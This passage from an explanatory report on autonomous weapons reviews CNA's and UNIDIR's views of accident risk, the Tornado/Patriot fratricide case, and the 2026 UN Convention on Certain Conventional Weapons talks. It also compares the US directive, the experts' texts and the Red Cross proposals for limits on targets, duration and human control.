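Lawrence Lewis of CNA, an American research organisation that works for the navy, thinks the debate focuses on the wrong dangers. In *AI and Autonomy in War* (Lewis, 2018), he examines common fears, including that AI will destroy humanity, that nobody will be accountable, and that machines cannot tell soldiers from civilians. He argues that such fears either do not match current technology or ignore that armed forces use weapons as one part of a larger process for applying force. He considers the risk from these concerns low, as measured by civilian casualties and fratricide.

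He does not conclude that the weapons are safe. He wants armed forces to address less dramatic risks in operations, in how institutions develop and test weapons, and in law and policy. He also warns that AI could make the reasons for choosing a target harder to see. He thinks human control should cover the whole process, not only the final decision to fire.

The Tornado case supports his point about control. Planners could have routed the aircraft away from the battery, the army could have narrowed the missile criteria, and someone could have loaded the missing codes, all before the crew had to decide anything. The case gives less support to his view that the common fears carry little risk, because the immediate cause was that a machine mistook a friendly aircraft for an enemy missile.

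UNIDIR's accident study, published two years earlier, gives a reason to doubt that better management of the process can be enough. It applies normal accident theory to autonomous weapons and argues that at least some will probably be complex and tightly coupled enough to make accidents inevitable. It counts any harm to unintended people, or at an unintended time or place, as an accident. Assigning responsibility after an attack does not prevent such accidents, and according to the study, teams of people and machines probably cannot prevent them on their own.

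UNIDIR and Lewis both cite the 2010 explosion of the Deepwater Horizon oil rig as evidence. UNIDIR lists it among disasters that happened despite careful design, organisation and training. Lewis writes that BP's chief executive had promised to put safety first and made employees use lids on their coffee cups, while managers failed to deal with the risks on the rig. An American investigation blamed the management, which fits Lewis's reading better. This does not show that good management would prevent every such accident, and Lewis gives no accident rates for autonomous weapons to show that it would.

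The Patriot record gives reasons both to prepare better and to limit the harm one failure can do. If most accidents come from poor preparation, armed forces should focus on training, routes and tests. If some will happen anyway, they also need limits such as fewer missiles, shorter missions and a lock after two shots.

### The UN talks

Directive 3000.09 binds only American forces, and the Department of Defense can rewrite it. Governments have discussed international rules since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which also sets standards for mine self-destruction. The convention's 128 member states decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision.

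Countries have not yet agreed on a treaty text. The strongest agreement so far is a report that the convention's group of government experts adopted by consensus in 2023. It rules out weapons that cannot comply with the laws of war, and calls for limits on targets, duration, area and scale "when necessary". The experts' later working drafts keep such limits and also require "context-appropriate human judgement and control".

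The International Committee of the Red Cross proposes stricter rules that would ban unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people directly, and would place binding restrictions on the rest.

| Subject | US directive, 2023 | Experts' texts | Red Cross proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictability | Tests must give sufficient confidence that the weapon works as expected | No weapons that cannot comply with the laws of war | Ban on weapons with unpredictable effects |
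| Targets | Senior review for autonomous weapons that target people | Limits on types of target when necessary | Ban on targeting people, limits on other targets |
| Duration and area | Limits that match the commander's intentions | Limits when necessary | Binding limits |
| Intervention | Clear controls for switching off; stop or ask an operator if limits cannot be met | Human judgement and control suited to the context | Supervision, with the ability to intervene and switch off in time |

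The Red Cross's proposed ban on targeting people would prohibit a sentry gun in automatic mode. Phalanx could remain in use against missiles at sea. It is harder to tell whether a ban on unpredictable weapons would cover the Harpy. An engineer can read its targeting rule and predict how it will respond to any signal, but the person who launches it cannot know which radar it will find or who will be nearby. The ban's effect on rule-based weapons would therefore depend on whether a treaty required users to predict the software's response or the consequences of the attack.

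Before the convention's review conference in Geneva in November 2026, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiating a binding agreement. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that around 100 countries supported binding rules within a fairly short time, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the approach. According to The News' *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026), Russia's procedural objections also forced several formal meetings to be cancelled.

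The conference ended early on 21 November with a compromise. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the compromise gave the experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal form, which could be a binding protocol. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement", though the secretary-general had wanted a binding agreement by the end of 2026. The Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate one, pointing to a resolution from the month before in which 163 states had called for negotiations on "an instrument". An instrument need not be binding, which may explain why the resolution had more support than the 100 supporters of quick binding rules.

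NetNewsLedger's *UN-backed talks extend autonomous weapons discussions without binding rules* (2026) notes that the decision creates no new restrictions and that existing humanitarian law still applies. Governments that oppose a treaty mainly argue from this existing law, which already forbids indiscriminate attacks and requires precautions, whatever the weapon. A new treaty with a loose definition might also restrict missile defences that save lives. Besides the three countries named in November, Harvard Law School's Human Rights Clinic's *New US Policy on Autonomous Weapons Flawed* lists Australia, China, India, Iran, South Korea, Turkey and the United Kingdom among those that resisted negotiations in earlier years.

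Existing law settles some cases, such as a deliberate attack on civilians, but it does not specify how long a Harpy may search, or how large an area it may cover, before the attack becomes too uncertain. Governments can agree on such limits numerically, as they did for self-destructing mines. A definition could also exempt supervised defence against missiles, as the American directive does in its review process.

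Directive 3000.09's limits on time and area are already close to what many treaty supporters want. The larger disagreement is over who may change or waive the limits. The deputy secretary of defence can waive the senior review, and the president could order a new directive with a single memorandum. A treaty would make such changes harder for the countries that joined it.

Supporters could also negotiate outside the convention, where no country would have a veto, as governments did for the Ottawa ban on anti-personnel mines. They could then agree on stricter rules much sooner. But the United States and Russia never joined the Ottawa treaty, and a treaty on autonomous weapons would bind them only if they joined it.
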